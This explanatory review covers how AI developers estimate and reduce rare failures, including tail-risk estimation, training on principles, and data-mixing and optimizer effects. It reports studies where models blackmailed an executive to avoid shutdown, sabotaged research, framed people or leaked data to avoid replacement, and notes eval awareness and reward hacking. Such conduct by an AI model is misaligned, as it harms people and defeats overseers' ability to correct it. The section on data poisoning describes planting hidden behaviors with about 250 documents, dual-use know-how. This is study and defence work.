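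Both situations were foreseeable. Waymo had known about closed freeway ramps since at least June, and its August post gave a police officer's hand signals as an example of something its cars must understand. Eliminating every variation of a failure seems harder than discovering the failure. Nobody outside the company knows how many other failures simulation prevented, so the recalls don't show that it is useless. Waymo says its safety data show that its cars already make roads safer, which can be true even if they fail repeatedly in one rare situation.

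### What an unsuccessful search proves

Suppose a developer tests a model 10,000 times and it never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^10,000, which falls to 5% when p is about 0.03%. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate, and a model at that bound would fail about 300,000 times in a billion uses. After n trials without a failure, the bound is roughly 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than once in a billion uses would take about three billion trials.

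Testing emergencies separately takes far fewer conversations than testing random ones. If a model handles 300 emergencies without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate in emergencies is about 1%. If one conversation in 10,000 is an emergency, that means at most about one missed emergency per million conversations. Reaching the same bound with random conversations would take about three million of them. But the 300 test cases have to be a fair sample of real emergencies, including kinds nobody has thought of.

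The calculation doesn't apply to an adversarial search, because attacks are not a random sample of what users do. Ten thousand failed attacks show that one attacker's methods seldom work, and a successful attack shows that a failure is possible but not how often it will happen. Realistic conversations may be better than difficult ones for predicting rates. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) estimated misbehavior rates by simulating a model's use before release. These estimates were more accurate than ones based on adversarially selected conversations from real use.

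A search that finds no failures is even weaker evidence of safety if the model behaves differently when it suspects a test. Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* lists this possibility along with two simpler ones, that users will try inputs the testers didn't and that attackers will have more resources than the testers. The Center wants to estimate the probability of a catastrophe from the model's internal structure, without finding an input that causes one. For example, if a catastrophe requires 20 internal features to be active at once, and each is active 1% of the time, the probability is 10⁻⁴⁰ if the features are independent, but could be as high as 1% if they share a cause. In the Center's experiments, such methods had not yet done better than *importance sampling*, which makes rare events artificially common and then corrects the estimate to account for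 this.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues, in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, used importance sampling, drawing answers from deliberately unsafe versions of a model to estimate how often the original gives harmful ones. Suppose a question gets a harmful answer 0.01% of the time from the original model and 10% of the time from the unsafe one. In 500 attempts, the original would probably give no harmful answers, but the unsafe version would give about 50. Each of those 50 then counts as about a thousandth of a harmful answer on average, because the original is a thousand times less likely to give one. The method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary testing. But it measures how often a given question gets a harmful answer, so the developer still has to find the dangerous questions.

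### Extrapolating from the worst scores

Even a test with no failures shows how close the model came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this information to predict the worst case among far more questions than they had tested. For each question, they measured the probability p that the model would give a particular harmful answer, and converted it into a score:

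score = −ln(−ln p)

For many random quantities, the logarithm of the share of cases above a high score falls in nearly a straight line as the score rises. Jones and colleagues fitted a line to the ten highest scores in the test and extended it to rarer questions.

Suppose the riskiest question in 100 has a 0.0005% chance of getting the harmful answer, and the riskiest in 1,000 has a 0.01% chance. The logarithms of these probabilities are about −12.2 and −9.2, so testing ten times as many questions shrank the logarithm by about a quarter. If each further tenfold increase has the same effect, the highest probability should be about 0.1% among 10,000 questions, 0.5% among 100,000 and 2% among a million. A developer could make this forecast even if the model never gave the harmful answer during testing.

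Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used 100 to 1,000 questions to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. It was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Forecasts that are too low are the dangerous ones, and *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) describes two ways they arise. The scores may curve upward beyond the tested range, so that a straight-line forecast falls below them. Or real use may include a rare kind of question that is missing from the test. If one question in 100 million is of this kind, a test of a million questions would probably contain none, while ten billion real questions would contain about 100. The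 line would then describe only the other questions. If the model's scores on common questions carry little information about its scores on the rare kind, no method of extrapolation can correct the forecast.

The problem also occurs with real data. Schwarzer and Niekum used real users' messages marked as toxic, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. Forecasts of the highest probability were too low for all eleven language models they tested, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters.

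They propose changing the model so that the forecast becomes accurate. They repeatedly divided a large set of questions into a small test and a large simulated deployment, then trained the model to reduce the error in forecasting the deployment from the test. The model could have become more predictable by becoming more dangerous, so they blocked any adjustment that would directly raise a question's risk score. In a game where users try to extract a secret password, 0.32% of the questions were unusually strong attacks, so a test of 44 questions usually contained none and a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. Training reduced the squared forecast error by a factor of about 60 on new passwords and made the worst leaks much less likely. But the training questions included strong attacks of the same kind, and a developer has no such examples of a danger nobody has anticipated.

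## The view that reasons transfer better than rare examples

Some researchers hope to prepare models for unanticipated dangers by training them on the reasons for good behavior as well as the behavior itself. A model that has learned that water conducts electricity, and that a person's safety matters more than a carpet stain, has what it needs to answer both a message about a wet socket and one about a hair dryer beside a full bath. Explanations of principles are also easier to find than examples of emergencies, since ordinary text contains many explanations of electricity and arguments about ethics.

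### Too many corner cases to patch

*What's Hard About Long Tails?* argues that fixing failures as they turn up, as developers usually do, can't make a system highly reliable. Once the easy problems are gone, a self-driving car mostly fails when several of its parts interact in an unusual way. If the car has 100 parts and any six of them can interact to cause a new kind of failure, there are about 1.2 billion possible combinations. (The essay gives a trillion because it counts the same six parts in every possible order.) Each of these *corner cases* is rare and different in kind from the others, so patching one doesn't fix the rest.

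How much this matters depends on how evenly the failures are spread. If all 1.2 billion possible failures are equally likely, patching a million of them prevents less than 0.1% of the failures that occur. If their frequencies follow the Zipf distribution that Feldman used, patching the million most common ones prevents about two-thirds. One reader objected that a large number of possible failures doesn't make them likely, and that real cars fail in simpler ways, such as by mistaking a woman holding a bicycle for a woman riding one. But even in the Zipf case, about a third of failures would still occur, and each would be so rare that a developer would be unlikely to find it.

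The argument shows that patching may fail, but it doesn't show that teaching principles will succeed. Another reader pointed out that people can often do an unfamiliar task with few mistakes once somebody explains it, because they draw on general reasoning and knowledge of the world. If models can do the same, one principle could replace a huge number of patches. Suppose a principle applies to half of 1.2 billion equally likely corner cases, and the model applies it correctly 80% of the time. It would eliminate 40% of the failures, as many as 480 million separate patches would. The author replied that being good at predicting the world doesn't guarantee that an AI will do what people want. Experiments are needed to find out whether models act on the principles they learn.

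### Blackmail, sabotage and framing

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic, 2026) compares training on good conduct with training on the reasons for it. It uses *honeypots*, fictional scenarios in which a model can advance its goals by doing something wrong. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude learned to blackmail by reading stories about evil AI* (2026) describes the best-known one. An AI system monitors the email of a company, Summit Bridge, where an executive is about to shut the system down. The system learns from the emails that he is having an affair, and can threaten to expose him. In the other two scenarios, the model can sabotage research or frame somebody for a crime.

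Claude Opus 4 chose blackmail in up to 96% of trials, according to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, a shorter account of the same work. Kutasov and colleagues attribute this to the safety training for the Claude 4 models, nearly all of which was chat without tools for sending email or taking other actions. In the honeypots, the models seem to have relied on what they had learned in pretraining about how AIs behave in dramatic stories. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved worse when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude, which fits this explanation.

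The researchers first tried training on examples. They used Claude to write tens of thousands of scenarios much like the tests and kept about 10,000 responses in which the model behaved well. Fine-tuning Claude Sonnet 4 on these responses only reduced its average rate of misconduct on the three tests from 22% to 15%.

They then generated new sets of responses with added instructions, such as to oppose deception and to leave final decisions to people, and removed the instructions before training. The model declined to misbehave in both the original and new responses, but gave more thought to the ethics in the new ones. In one original response, an AI that assesses damaged fishing boats declines to sabotage a rival system after a long analysis of its own goals. In a new one, an AI with a chance to alter performance data reasons that this would be falsifying records, and decides to object openly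 to the unfair measure instead. Training on the best new set reduced misconduct to about 3%, and training on a larger version reduced it to about 1%.

| Training data | Tokens | Misconduct |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 0 | 22% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct | 30 million | 15% |
| Scenarios like the tests, good conduct with ethical reasoning | 29 million | 3% |
| The same, larger set | 85 million | 1% |
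| Advice to users facing a dilemma | 3 million | 1% |

The researchers repeated some of the comparisons with each dataset cut to 8,000 conversations and got similar results, so the number of examples doesn't explain the difference.

### Advice for people in a dilemma

The advice data looked much less like the tests. The person faced the dilemma instead of the AI, which had no tools and nothing to gain. In one conversation, attackers are exploiting the delay caused by a power grid's rule that humans must approve any automatic defense affecting more than 10% of the network. The grid's security architect asks whether to raise the limit to 20% or 25%. Claude declines to pick a number, because the decision affects essential services and should involve the operations teams and the company's leaders. It suggests allowing fast automatic responses where they are easy to reverse, and asks what caused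 the blackout that led to the rule.

This dataset matched the best result on the honeypots with one twenty-eighth of the tokens. The resulting model also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behavior, whereas training on good conduct in near-copies of the honeypots had not improved results on that audit. Anthropic saw something similar in its released models. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was trained on scenarios like the honeypots, almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The two models differ in many other ways, so the comparison is only suggestive.

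The quality of the advice mattered a lot. Claude first answered each question under instructions to follow its constitution, Anthropic's detailed account of the values and behavior it intends for Claude (*Claude's Constitution*, 2026). Claude then rewrote the answer using the relevant part of the constitution. When the researchers skipped this rewriting, misconduct was 19%, barely better than with no additional training. Skipping a separate step that improved the users' questions raised misconduct only to 2%, a change within the margin of error. The unrevised answers were already advice about ethical dilemmas, and most of them presumably gave some reasons, so giving reasons is apparently not enough if the reasons are mediocre.

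### Documents and stories

Kutasov and colleagues also taught principles without any conversations about dilemmas. They generated stories about AIs that behave well and documents about the constitution, such as blog posts, academic papers and podcast transcripts. They trained a model on this material and then gave it some general chat training. A large set of these documents and stories that emphasized the stories reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The starting rate was higher than in the earlier experiments because this test covered only blackmail and the model had received much less training as an assistant.

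None of the stories was specifically about blackmail, and many were about ordinary but difficult conversations. They described the character's thoughts as well as its actions, for example how it handled criticism or set boundaries. Adding about 12,000 such stories to the other documents reduced misconduct by a further factor of 1.3 to 3. However, stories did much worse than other documents in Tice and colleagues' *Alignment Pretraining*. Kutasov and colleagues are unsure what makes a story effective. They suspect the characters' psychological health matters, but any stories about kind and ethical AIs may be enough.

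In this experiment, the models that recalled the constitution better also blackmailed less, so the documents seem to have affected behavior as well as recall. But the models answered differently when asked what Claude believes than when asked what they themselves believe, and this difference persisted in Claude Opus 4.5. In a smaller model, the benefit of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning aimed at preventing harm.

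### Model spec midtraining

Examples of good behavior often fit more than one principle, so a model can learn the wrong one. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) proposed explaining the principle first. A *model spec* is a document that describes how a developer wants a model to behave. In *model spec midtraining*, the developer first trains the model on synthetic documents that discuss the spec and the reasons behind it, then fine-tunes it on examples of the behavior.

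Li and colleagues demonstrated the idea with fine-tuning examples that expressed preferences about cheese, such as cream cheese over Brie. These preferences could reflect a liking for affordable things, for American things, or just for certain cheeses. The researchers wrote one spec that explained the preferences by affordability and another that explained them by American culture. They trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, on each spec, then fine-tuned both copies on the same cheese examples. The copy trained on the affordability spec then preferred cheaper options in art, transportation and fashion, while the other took more pro-American positions on political questions. Since the fine-tuning was identical, the difference had to come from the explanations. The examples helped too, because copies trained only on a spec showed the intended values less strongly.

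For a more serious test, Li and colleagues wrote a spec about self-preservation, explaining how fear of being shut down can distort judgment and drawing on Buddhist ideas about impermanence. They fine-tuned the models on short conversations, then tested them as email agents that could avoid replacement by leaking data or endangering an employee.

| Training | Misconduct, Qwen2.5-32B | Misconduct, Qwen3-32B |
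|---|---|---|
| No additional training | 68% | 54% |
| Fine-tuning on conversations with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Midtraining on the spec, then fine-tuning | 5% | 7% |

The advantage can disappear with enough fine-tuning. When Li and colleagues increased the number of conversations to 80,000 for Qwen3-32B, fine-tuning with written reasoning caught up, and both methods brought misconduct close to zero. Those conversations also contained reasons, so this result is more about where to put the reasons than whether to include them.

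Li and colleagues also compared reasons with more detailed rules. They expanded five rules in two ways, either by explaining the values behind each rule or by adding many subrules. The two expanded specs were equally long, and both reduced misconduct compared with the bare rules. Explanations worked better against one fault, in which a model reinterprets its own safety rules to justify a harmful action. In Qwen2.5-32B, this happened in 20% of cases with the bare rules, 12% with subrules and 2% with explanations. In Qwen3-32B, the rates were 6%, 2% and 0%. The subrules did help in situations they didn't cover, which counts against a strong version of the corner-case argument.

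OpenAI has also begun to put more weight on values. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published in October 2026, the company reorganized its guidance around five values so that models can use good judgment in situations their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI is exploring new training methods to help models learn these values and concedes that its models don't yet fully reflect the document. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, objected that the five values are still rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasizes character. He also objected that many of the new examples have answers too obvious to teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The cheese experiment supports the second objection. If every plausible principle gives the same answer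 to an example, that example can't teach a model which principle to follow.

### Whether the reasons make the difference

In *Teaching Claude Why*, the responses with ethical reasoning were produced with added instructions that called for honesty, openness and deference to people, so they may have shown better judgment as well as explained it better. To isolate the effect of the reasons, researchers would have to keep the decisions the same and remove the explanations, or replace them with irrelevant text of the same length. The closest existing test is the comparison of explanations with subrules, in which explanations helped more but subrules also helped.

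Variety in the training data could explain some of the transfer. Kutasov and colleagues took ordinary chat training on refusing harmful requests and added more varied instructions and descriptions of tools the model never needed. The additions gave no reasons for good behavior, yet performance on the honeypots improved faster than without them. The effect was small but statistically significant.

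Good behavior learned through rewards can also transfer widely without documents that explain it. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) mixed a small amount of data on traits such as truthfulness, openness to correction and concern for human welfare into a model's reinforcement learning. The model did better on 44 of 53 tests than one given the same amount of training without these data. Training on health conversations alone also improved scores on tests of deception and reward hacking, in which a model gets a high score by exploiting flaws in the grading. This suggests that practice in realistic situations may be enough without explanations. But one of the rewarded traits was the ability to explain one's own thinking, so the training still involved reasons.

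Anthropic wrote the constitution, generated the training data, ran the tests and sells the resulting models. Two researchers who worked on *Teaching Claude Why* also advised Li and colleagues, so the two studies aren't independent. Google DeepMind's *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* is an outside check. Google DeepMind trained Gemini 3 Flash on single exchanges in which it gave difficult advice, then tested it in very different settings. In one, Gemini played a therapist and another model played a client with escalating delusions. The training made Gemini much less likely to confirm the delusions and brought mild to significant improvements on all four safety tests.

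Midtraining on documents was less dependable. It helped on most tests but not all, and for many weeks the team got no benefit from it and often damaged the model's general abilities. Early versions could list the intended traits but didn't reliably show them in conversation. The team also found that examples can teach an unintended lesson even when each one is sensible. After training on many conversations in which the AI asked for clarification, one model asked for it even when the question was "What is 1+1?". A chatbot trained on too many emergencies could similarly start to mistake ordinary conversations for emergencies.

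All of this evidence concerns behavior. The reasoning in the Anthropic experiments was an explanation written for the user, and a model can write a good explanation that had little influence on its decision. It may also behave well because it recognizes a test. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* discusses internal features that became much more prominent in Claude Sonnet 4.5 during alignment training, many of them associated with fake or suspicious content. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5, among other models, on near-copies of the honeypots, which may have taught it to spot them. Training on advice seems less likely to have this effect, but nobody has checked.

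The order of training may matter as well. In the forum discussion of *Model Spec Midtraining*, one reader worried that a model with an existing concept of itself might learn from the documents only what its developers want to see, and play along. One of the researchers replied that the documents normally come before any chat training. But for the tests of misconduct, the team had used models already trained as assistants.

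### Knowing what to do and noticing the danger

Kutasov and colleagues think it is sensible to fix narrow faults, such as a weakness to one particular jailbreak, by training directly on the cases in question. For blackmail, they taught principles instead because they considered it a symptom of a wider failure.

Many missed emergencies are closer to the narrow kind. In the honeypots, the emails make the affair and the planned shutdown clear, so the model only has to decide what to do. When someone has a headache that goes away outdoors, the hard part is noticing the danger. A model can't work out from ethical reasoning that this pattern can mean carbon monoxide. An explanation of how the gas builds up indoors might help it make the connection, but that is medical knowledge, and none of these experiments tested whether teaching such causes helps a model recognize a rare hazard.

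The closest evidence comes from Jagadeesh and colleagues, who repeated their training without any health or science conversations. The model still improved on health tests graded on criteria written by physicians. It can't have learned new medical facts from that training. More likely, habits such as admitting uncertainty helped it make better use of the facts it already had. A model with those habits might ask where the headaches happen before recommending a painkiller.

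## Does the number of examples matter, or their share of the data?

A model has to learn from its training data that a headache can be a sign of carbon monoxide poisoning, so a developer has to decide how many examples to include. A few hundred may be enough for a model of any size if the number of examples matters, but if their share of the data matters, the same few hundred become less effective as the developer adds ordinary text. The results of two studies from 2025 seem to conflict on this question.

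### Invented biographies and planted behavior

In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) trained models on web text mixed with biographies of invented people. Each biography gave a birth date, birth city, university, major and employer in about 100 tokens, and its wording varied each time it appeared. They tested each model by giving it the start of a sentence, such as one about a person's birthplace, and checking whether it filled in the right answer.

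How much the models recalled depended on the *mixing ratio*, the share of training data that comes from one chosen source. A model with 410 million parameters recalled almost nothing about 1.28 million people when their biographies made up 30% of its data, but got about 80% of the details right at 40%. A model with 70 million parameters, trained on 320,000 biographies, scored below 1% at ratios up to 25%, then 7% at 30% and 58% at 45%.

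Longer training did not make up for a low ratio.

| Model | Mixing ratio | Training tokens | Appearances of each biography | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million parameters | 30% | 32 billion | about 75 | near zero |
| 410 million parameters | 40% | 32 billion | about 100 | about 80% |
| 410 million parameters | 20% | 128 billion | about 200 | near zero |
| 70 million parameters | 40% | 32 billion | about 400 | 40% |
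| 70 million parameters | 20% | 512 billion | about 3,000 | near zero |

The larger model learned the biographies from 100 appearances at a ratio of 40% but not from 200 appearances at 20%, so the number of appearances can't explain the difference. As Gu and colleagues lowered the ratio for the smaller model, the training it needed to reach 40% accuracy grew faster than exponentially.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that learning depended more on the number of examples than on their share of the data. They trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and added 100, 250 or 500 documents meant to plant one hidden behavior. The attack never worked with 100 documents but worked at every model size with 250. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training tokens for the smallest model and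 0.00016% for the largest, so a twentyfold drop in share made no visible difference.

Souly and colleagues also trained their two smaller models on half and on double the usual amount of text. With double the text, 250 planted documents were enough to produce the behavior. If the behavior needed a fixed minimum share, about 63 should have been enough with half the text, but even 100 failed. In fine-tuning, too, the number of planted examples mattered a great deal, while raising the number of ordinary examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

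Souly and colleagues tested only a few narrow behaviors and left open whether more complex ones need more examples. They also found that further training on ordinary text slowly weakened a planted behavior.

### Capacity as a knapsack

Gu and colleagues explain the sudden jump by limited capacity. A model can store only so much information, and it reaches the lowest loss when each bit of storage is used where it reduces loss the most. This is like packing a knapsack that has a weight limit with the goods worth most per kilogram.

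Let r be the mixing ratio and p the frequency of each fact within the biographies. Storing one more bit about a fact lowers the average loss by r × p, and every such bit is worth the same until the facts run out. Web text gives diminishing returns, because its most useful regularities come first. If the loss on web text falls with capacity M as C + A × M^(−α), where A, C and α are constants, the facts are worth storing only when:

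r × p > (1 − r) × A × α × M^(−α−1)

The right-hand side is what the model would save by storing one more bit of web text. When it is larger than the left-hand side, the best model uses all its capacity for web text and learns none of the facts. Once the left-hand side is larger, all the facts become worth storing at the same time, because they are equally common, which is why learning starts so abruptly.

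A model can fail to learn facts even when it has more than enough capacity to store them. The details in each biography amount to about 46 bits, since there are 33,600 possible birth dates, 200 cities, 300 universities, 100 majors and 263 employers. All 1.28 million biographies therefore hold about 58 million bits. Gu and colleagues cite experiments in which models stored about two bits per parameter. At that rate, the 410-million-parameter model could store 820 million bits, and the biographies would have taken up only 7% of its capacity.

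The formula also gives the lowest frequency at which a model will learn a fact:

threshold frequency ∝ 1 / M^(α+1)

To test this, Gu and colleagues trained models of several sizes on 10,000 biographies that appeared at different frequencies. They measured an exponent of 1.15, compared with the 1.28 predicted from the loss on web text. At these exponents, a model ten times larger can learn facts that are 14 to 19 times rarer. Released models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families showed a similar pattern on questions about Wikipedia topics, with page views used as a proxy for frequency.

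Real text contains facts of many kinds and frequencies, so a model's overall knowledge should grow more smoothly than in these experiments, though each fact could still have its own threshold. Gu and colleagues ran most of their experiments only once because of the cost, and they trained their largest model, with 6.9 billion parameters, on just 1 billion tokens.

### One pattern or a million facts

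The two results may be compatible, although this is an inference from their numbers and neither paper makes it. The planted behavior is one pattern repeated 250 times, while the biographies are more than a million separate facts. Even if the pattern took 10,000 bits to store, it would use only as much space as about 220 biographies, or 0.001% of the 410-million-parameter model's capacity.

A pattern's place in the knapsack depends on how much loss it saves per bit, so taking few bits to store isn't enough. Concentrating the data on one pattern also increases the loss it saves per bit. At a mixing ratio of 30%, each biography made up about 0.00002% of the training data. The planted behavior's share was 7 times as large for the biggest model and 150 times as large for the smallest.

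Comparing shares of tokens exaggerates the difference, because the planted documents were longer than the biographies. Comparing how often each text appeared is fairer. The 410-million-parameter model began to learn the biographies at a ratio between 30%, where each appeared once every 430 million tokens, and 40%, where each appeared once every 320 million. The power law then gives a rough threshold for models of other sizes.

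| Model | Estimated threshold: one appearance per | With 250 documents: one per | With 100 documents: one per |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 500–700 million tokens | 48 million tokens | 120 million tokens |
| 13 billion parameters | 17–36 billion tokens | 1 billion tokens | 2.6 billion tokens |

By this estimate, the planted behavior was common enough in every case, even with 100 documents, where the models failed to learn it. Something else must have stopped them, most likely that the behavior appeared too few times. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates on a behavior, because models needed more examples when many of them fell in the same batch. A developer should therefore spread examples of an emergency through the training data.

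On this account, a model learns a pattern only if it makes up a large enough share of the data to be worth storing and appears enough times. The biographies appeared often enough but made up too small a share of the data. Only the number of planted documents mattered, because their share was large enough.

The estimate assumes that a bit used for the planted behavior reduces loss as much as a bit used for a biography, and it extrapolates a power law from a model 30 times smaller than the largest. If the law held up to a trillion parameters, the threshold would be one appearance in several trillion tokens. The number of examples would then be the main constraint for the largest models, while their share of the data would matter mostly for small ones, such as a classifier that screens messages for danger.

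*Data Value in the Age of Scaling* (2025) presents a theory in which the number of examples determines when a model learns rare knowledge. A model trained on real and synthetic text first learns common knowledge, then makes little progress, and finally learns rare knowledge once enough real examples of it have accumulated. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's theory of rare driving cases is harder to reconcile with the findings on planted documents, because it implies that a model needs more examples to learn a rarer case.

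### Counting the patterns in a hazard

Whether a few hundred examples are enough may therefore depend on whether a hazard is one pattern or many. "If you smell gas, leave the building" is close to a single pattern, at least for a model that recognizes descriptions of the smell. Dangerous drug combinations are more like the biographies. 500 drugs form 124,750 pairs, and if each pair needed 250 examples, the developer would have to find or write about 31 million.

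But most of those pairs are not independent. If the 500 drugs fall into 20 classes and the danger depends only on the classes, there are 190 pairs of different classes to learn, which would take 47,500 examples at 250 each. A model that already knows the classes has a few patterns to learn instead of many facts, much as with coupling in Feldman's theory. The figure of 250 is only for illustration, since it comes from a very different behavior.

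A model can also fail to learn a single pattern until the text containing it reaches a certain share of the training data. In another experiment, Gu and colleagues added examples of finding the largest of 30 numbers to a collection of mathematical text. The examples made up less than 0.02% of the collection's tokens. Performance again jumped as the collection's share of the training data rose. When that share was half, the 70-million-parameter model solved 60% of new problems after seeing fewer than 3,500 different examples. There are 10⁶⁰ possible lists of numbers, so the model must have learned a general method.

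### Ordinary examples that compete or contrast

The rest of the data can also affect how many examples a model needs. In *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning*, Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) conjectured that if the best learner needs n good examples to get a particular input right, a training set of N examples can contain at most about N/n bad ones before a model gets that input wrong. With n = 1,000, that is roughly 1,000 bad examples in a million and 10,000 in ten million. They proved the relationship in several simple settings.

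Share matters here because the good and bad examples teach different responses to the same input. The behavior that Souly and colleagues planted had little such competition, since ordinary text taught the models nothing about when to show it. But many emergencies do have competition, as when thousands of answers about carpet stains recommend water and only a few mention a wet socket. Such a hazard's share of similar-looking messages may matter more than its share of the whole dataset.

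Adding ordinary examples can also help a model learn a rare behavior. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a model on 5,000 examples associated with an unwanted behavior, and it never showed the behavior. When they added 100,000 contrasting examples without it, the model showed the behavior in 72% of the relevant test responses. With the total fixed at 30,000 examples, the effect peaked when 30% were associated with the behavior and vanished when all of them were. The number of such examples still mattered in a different task, where using 100 instead of 600, with the same total, cut the rate from 77% to 8%.

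Clarke and colleagues suggest that the contrast lets a model learn which feature of the input goes with the behavior. If the same holds for emergencies, a developer should pair messages about carbon monoxide with messages about ordinary headaches. That would lower the emergencies' share of the data but make it clearer what sets them apart.

The share of examples in the data matters for a model's general quality. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted varying shares of the pretraining data and measured how much worse the models predicted clean text. The damage followed an approximate power law in the corrupted share, with an exponent that changed with model size and training time. This doesn't conflict with the result for planted documents, because a model can learn one narrow behavior while its average performance hardly changes.

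### How the optimizer treats rare cases

The *optimizer*, the procedure that turns gradients into changes in the parameters, affects how quickly a model learns rare cases. Plain gradient descent changes each parameter in proportion to its gradient. *Heavy-Tailed Class Imbalance and Why Adam Outperforms Gradient Descent on Language Models* uses a simple model to show why this is slow. Each class of examples has its own parameter w, which should reach zero, and makes up a share π of the data. With a step size of α, the parameter after t steps is:

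w(t) = (1 − απ)ᵗ × w(0)

If α is 1, a class that makes up half of the data loses half of its remaining error at every step. A class that makes up 0.01% needs about 7,000 steps to halve its error. A much larger step size would speed up learning on the rare class but make training unstable on the common one.

In this model, a rare class must appear as many times as a common one to be learned equally well, which takes more training steps. With 1,000 examples per step, removing 90% of the error takes about 230 steps for a class with a 1% share and 23,000 steps for one with a 0.01% share. In both cases, the class appears about 2,300 times. Under plain gradient descent, the number of examples therefore determines how well a class is learned, as long as training runs long enough.

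*Adam*, long the standard optimizer for language models, divides each parameter's update by the typical size of its recent gradients. In the simple model, the share π then cancels out, so the parameters for rare and common classes move equally fast. The researchers tested this on handwritten digits. To the ten original classes, with about 5,000 images each, they added about 10,000 new classes with five images each, so the new classes made up half of the data. Gradient descent made almost no progress on the new classes, while Adam made progress on both halves.

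Adam adjusts each parameter separately, which works less well when rare and common facts depend on the same parameters. A newer optimizer, *Muon*, adjusts a whole matrix of parameters at once. It splits the gradient G into perpendicular directions:

G = s₁u₁v₁ᵀ + s₂u₂v₂ᵀ + s₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each s is the strength of one direction. Muon sets all the strengths to about 1 before making the update. If one fact is 10,000 times as common as another and each has its own direction, gradient descent initially pushes 10,000 times as hard on the common one, while Muon pushes equally hard on both.

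*Muon Outperforms Adam in Tail-End Associative Memory Learning* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared the optimizers on a 160-million-parameter model. The model had to answer questions about more than 200,000 invented people, a few of whom appeared very often and most rarely. All the optimizers did well on the people who appeared often. Adam did better than gradient descent on the rare ones, and Muon did substantially better than Adam.

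The researchers also proved that a one-layer model learns rare and common facts almost equally well when trained with Muon, while with Adam the balance depends on how the model encodes the facts. The proof assumes that the facts have perpendicular representations, which is impossible when a model stores more facts than it has dimensions (superposition). In a real model, Llama 3 8B, the angles between the representations of 3,000 facts averaged close to 90 degrees.

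Muon's advantage may be mostly that it learns rare patterns sooner. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues (2025), in *How Muon's Spectral Design Benefits Generalization*, analyzed a linear model in which a simplified Muon learned common and rare components at the same rate. Gradient descent learned the common ones first but eventually reached the same solution. In an experiment with colored digits, where color was misleading in 1% of the training images, Muon was more accurate on such images, especially early in training.

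Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Muon Outperforms Adam*, offer another explanation. If the loss curves upward along a training step, the step can reduce the loss by less than it otherwise would. In a model with 124 million parameters, the curvature along Adam's steps was on average 1.76 times that along Muon's. The gap widened as the data became more imbalanced.

These experiments don't show that a better optimizer would remove Gu and colleagues' threshold. Their theory assumes a model that already makes the best possible use of its capacity, so the optimizer would affect only how soon a model reaches that point. The test with 200,000 people couldn't settle this, because the biographies weren't mixed with web text.

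### Fewer facts and shorter wording

If a fact is too rare to be worth storing, a developer can make it more common without giving the whole subject a larger share of the data. Gu and colleagues tested two ways to do this, one of which was to discard some facts at random and show the rest more often.

They kept the mixing ratio at 20% for the 410-million-parameter model and varied how many of the 1.28 million biographies they included.

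| Biographies kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0.4% |
| 62.5% | 1.2% |
| 56.25% | 40% |
| 50% | 37% |
| 25% | 24% |

The scores appear to count the discarded biographies as failures, since the score when a quarter of the biographies were kept is just below 25%. If so, the model learned nearly all the biographies it saw in that run. Average accuracy on five general tests was about one percentage point lower than for a model trained on web text alone. Raising the mixing ratio to 30% with all the biographies lowered accuracy by two points, and the model learned almost nothing from them.

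The other remedy was to state the facts more compactly. Gu and colleagues tested this on about 275,000 real Wikipedia biographies, at a mixing ratio of 10%. They reduced each biography to a line with the person's name, birth date and occupation, and added these lines to the full text without changing the ratio. When the short lines amounted to 10% of the length of the original biographies, the model learned four times as many facts. At 30%, it learned 20 times as many, although each fact appeared only about three times as often as before. A threshold would produce such a large gain from a modest increase in frequency.

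For emergencies, the first remedy means teaching fewer hazards. A developer would want to choose them by expected harm, because random selection could discard gas leaks and keep something trivial. In the table, using 62.5% of the biographies instead of 56% eliminated almost all of the learning, so adding a few more hazards to a small model's training data could prevent it from learning the ones it would otherwise have learned.

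Compact wording works well for facts such as "a headache that clears up outdoors can mean carbon monoxide." It works less well for manipulation or a user in crisis, because the model must recognize many indirect ways of saying something, and a one-line summary leaves those out. Gu and colleagues tested whether models could recall the facts when asked, which is easier than noticing that a fact applies to a message about something else.

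### An experiment that could settle the question

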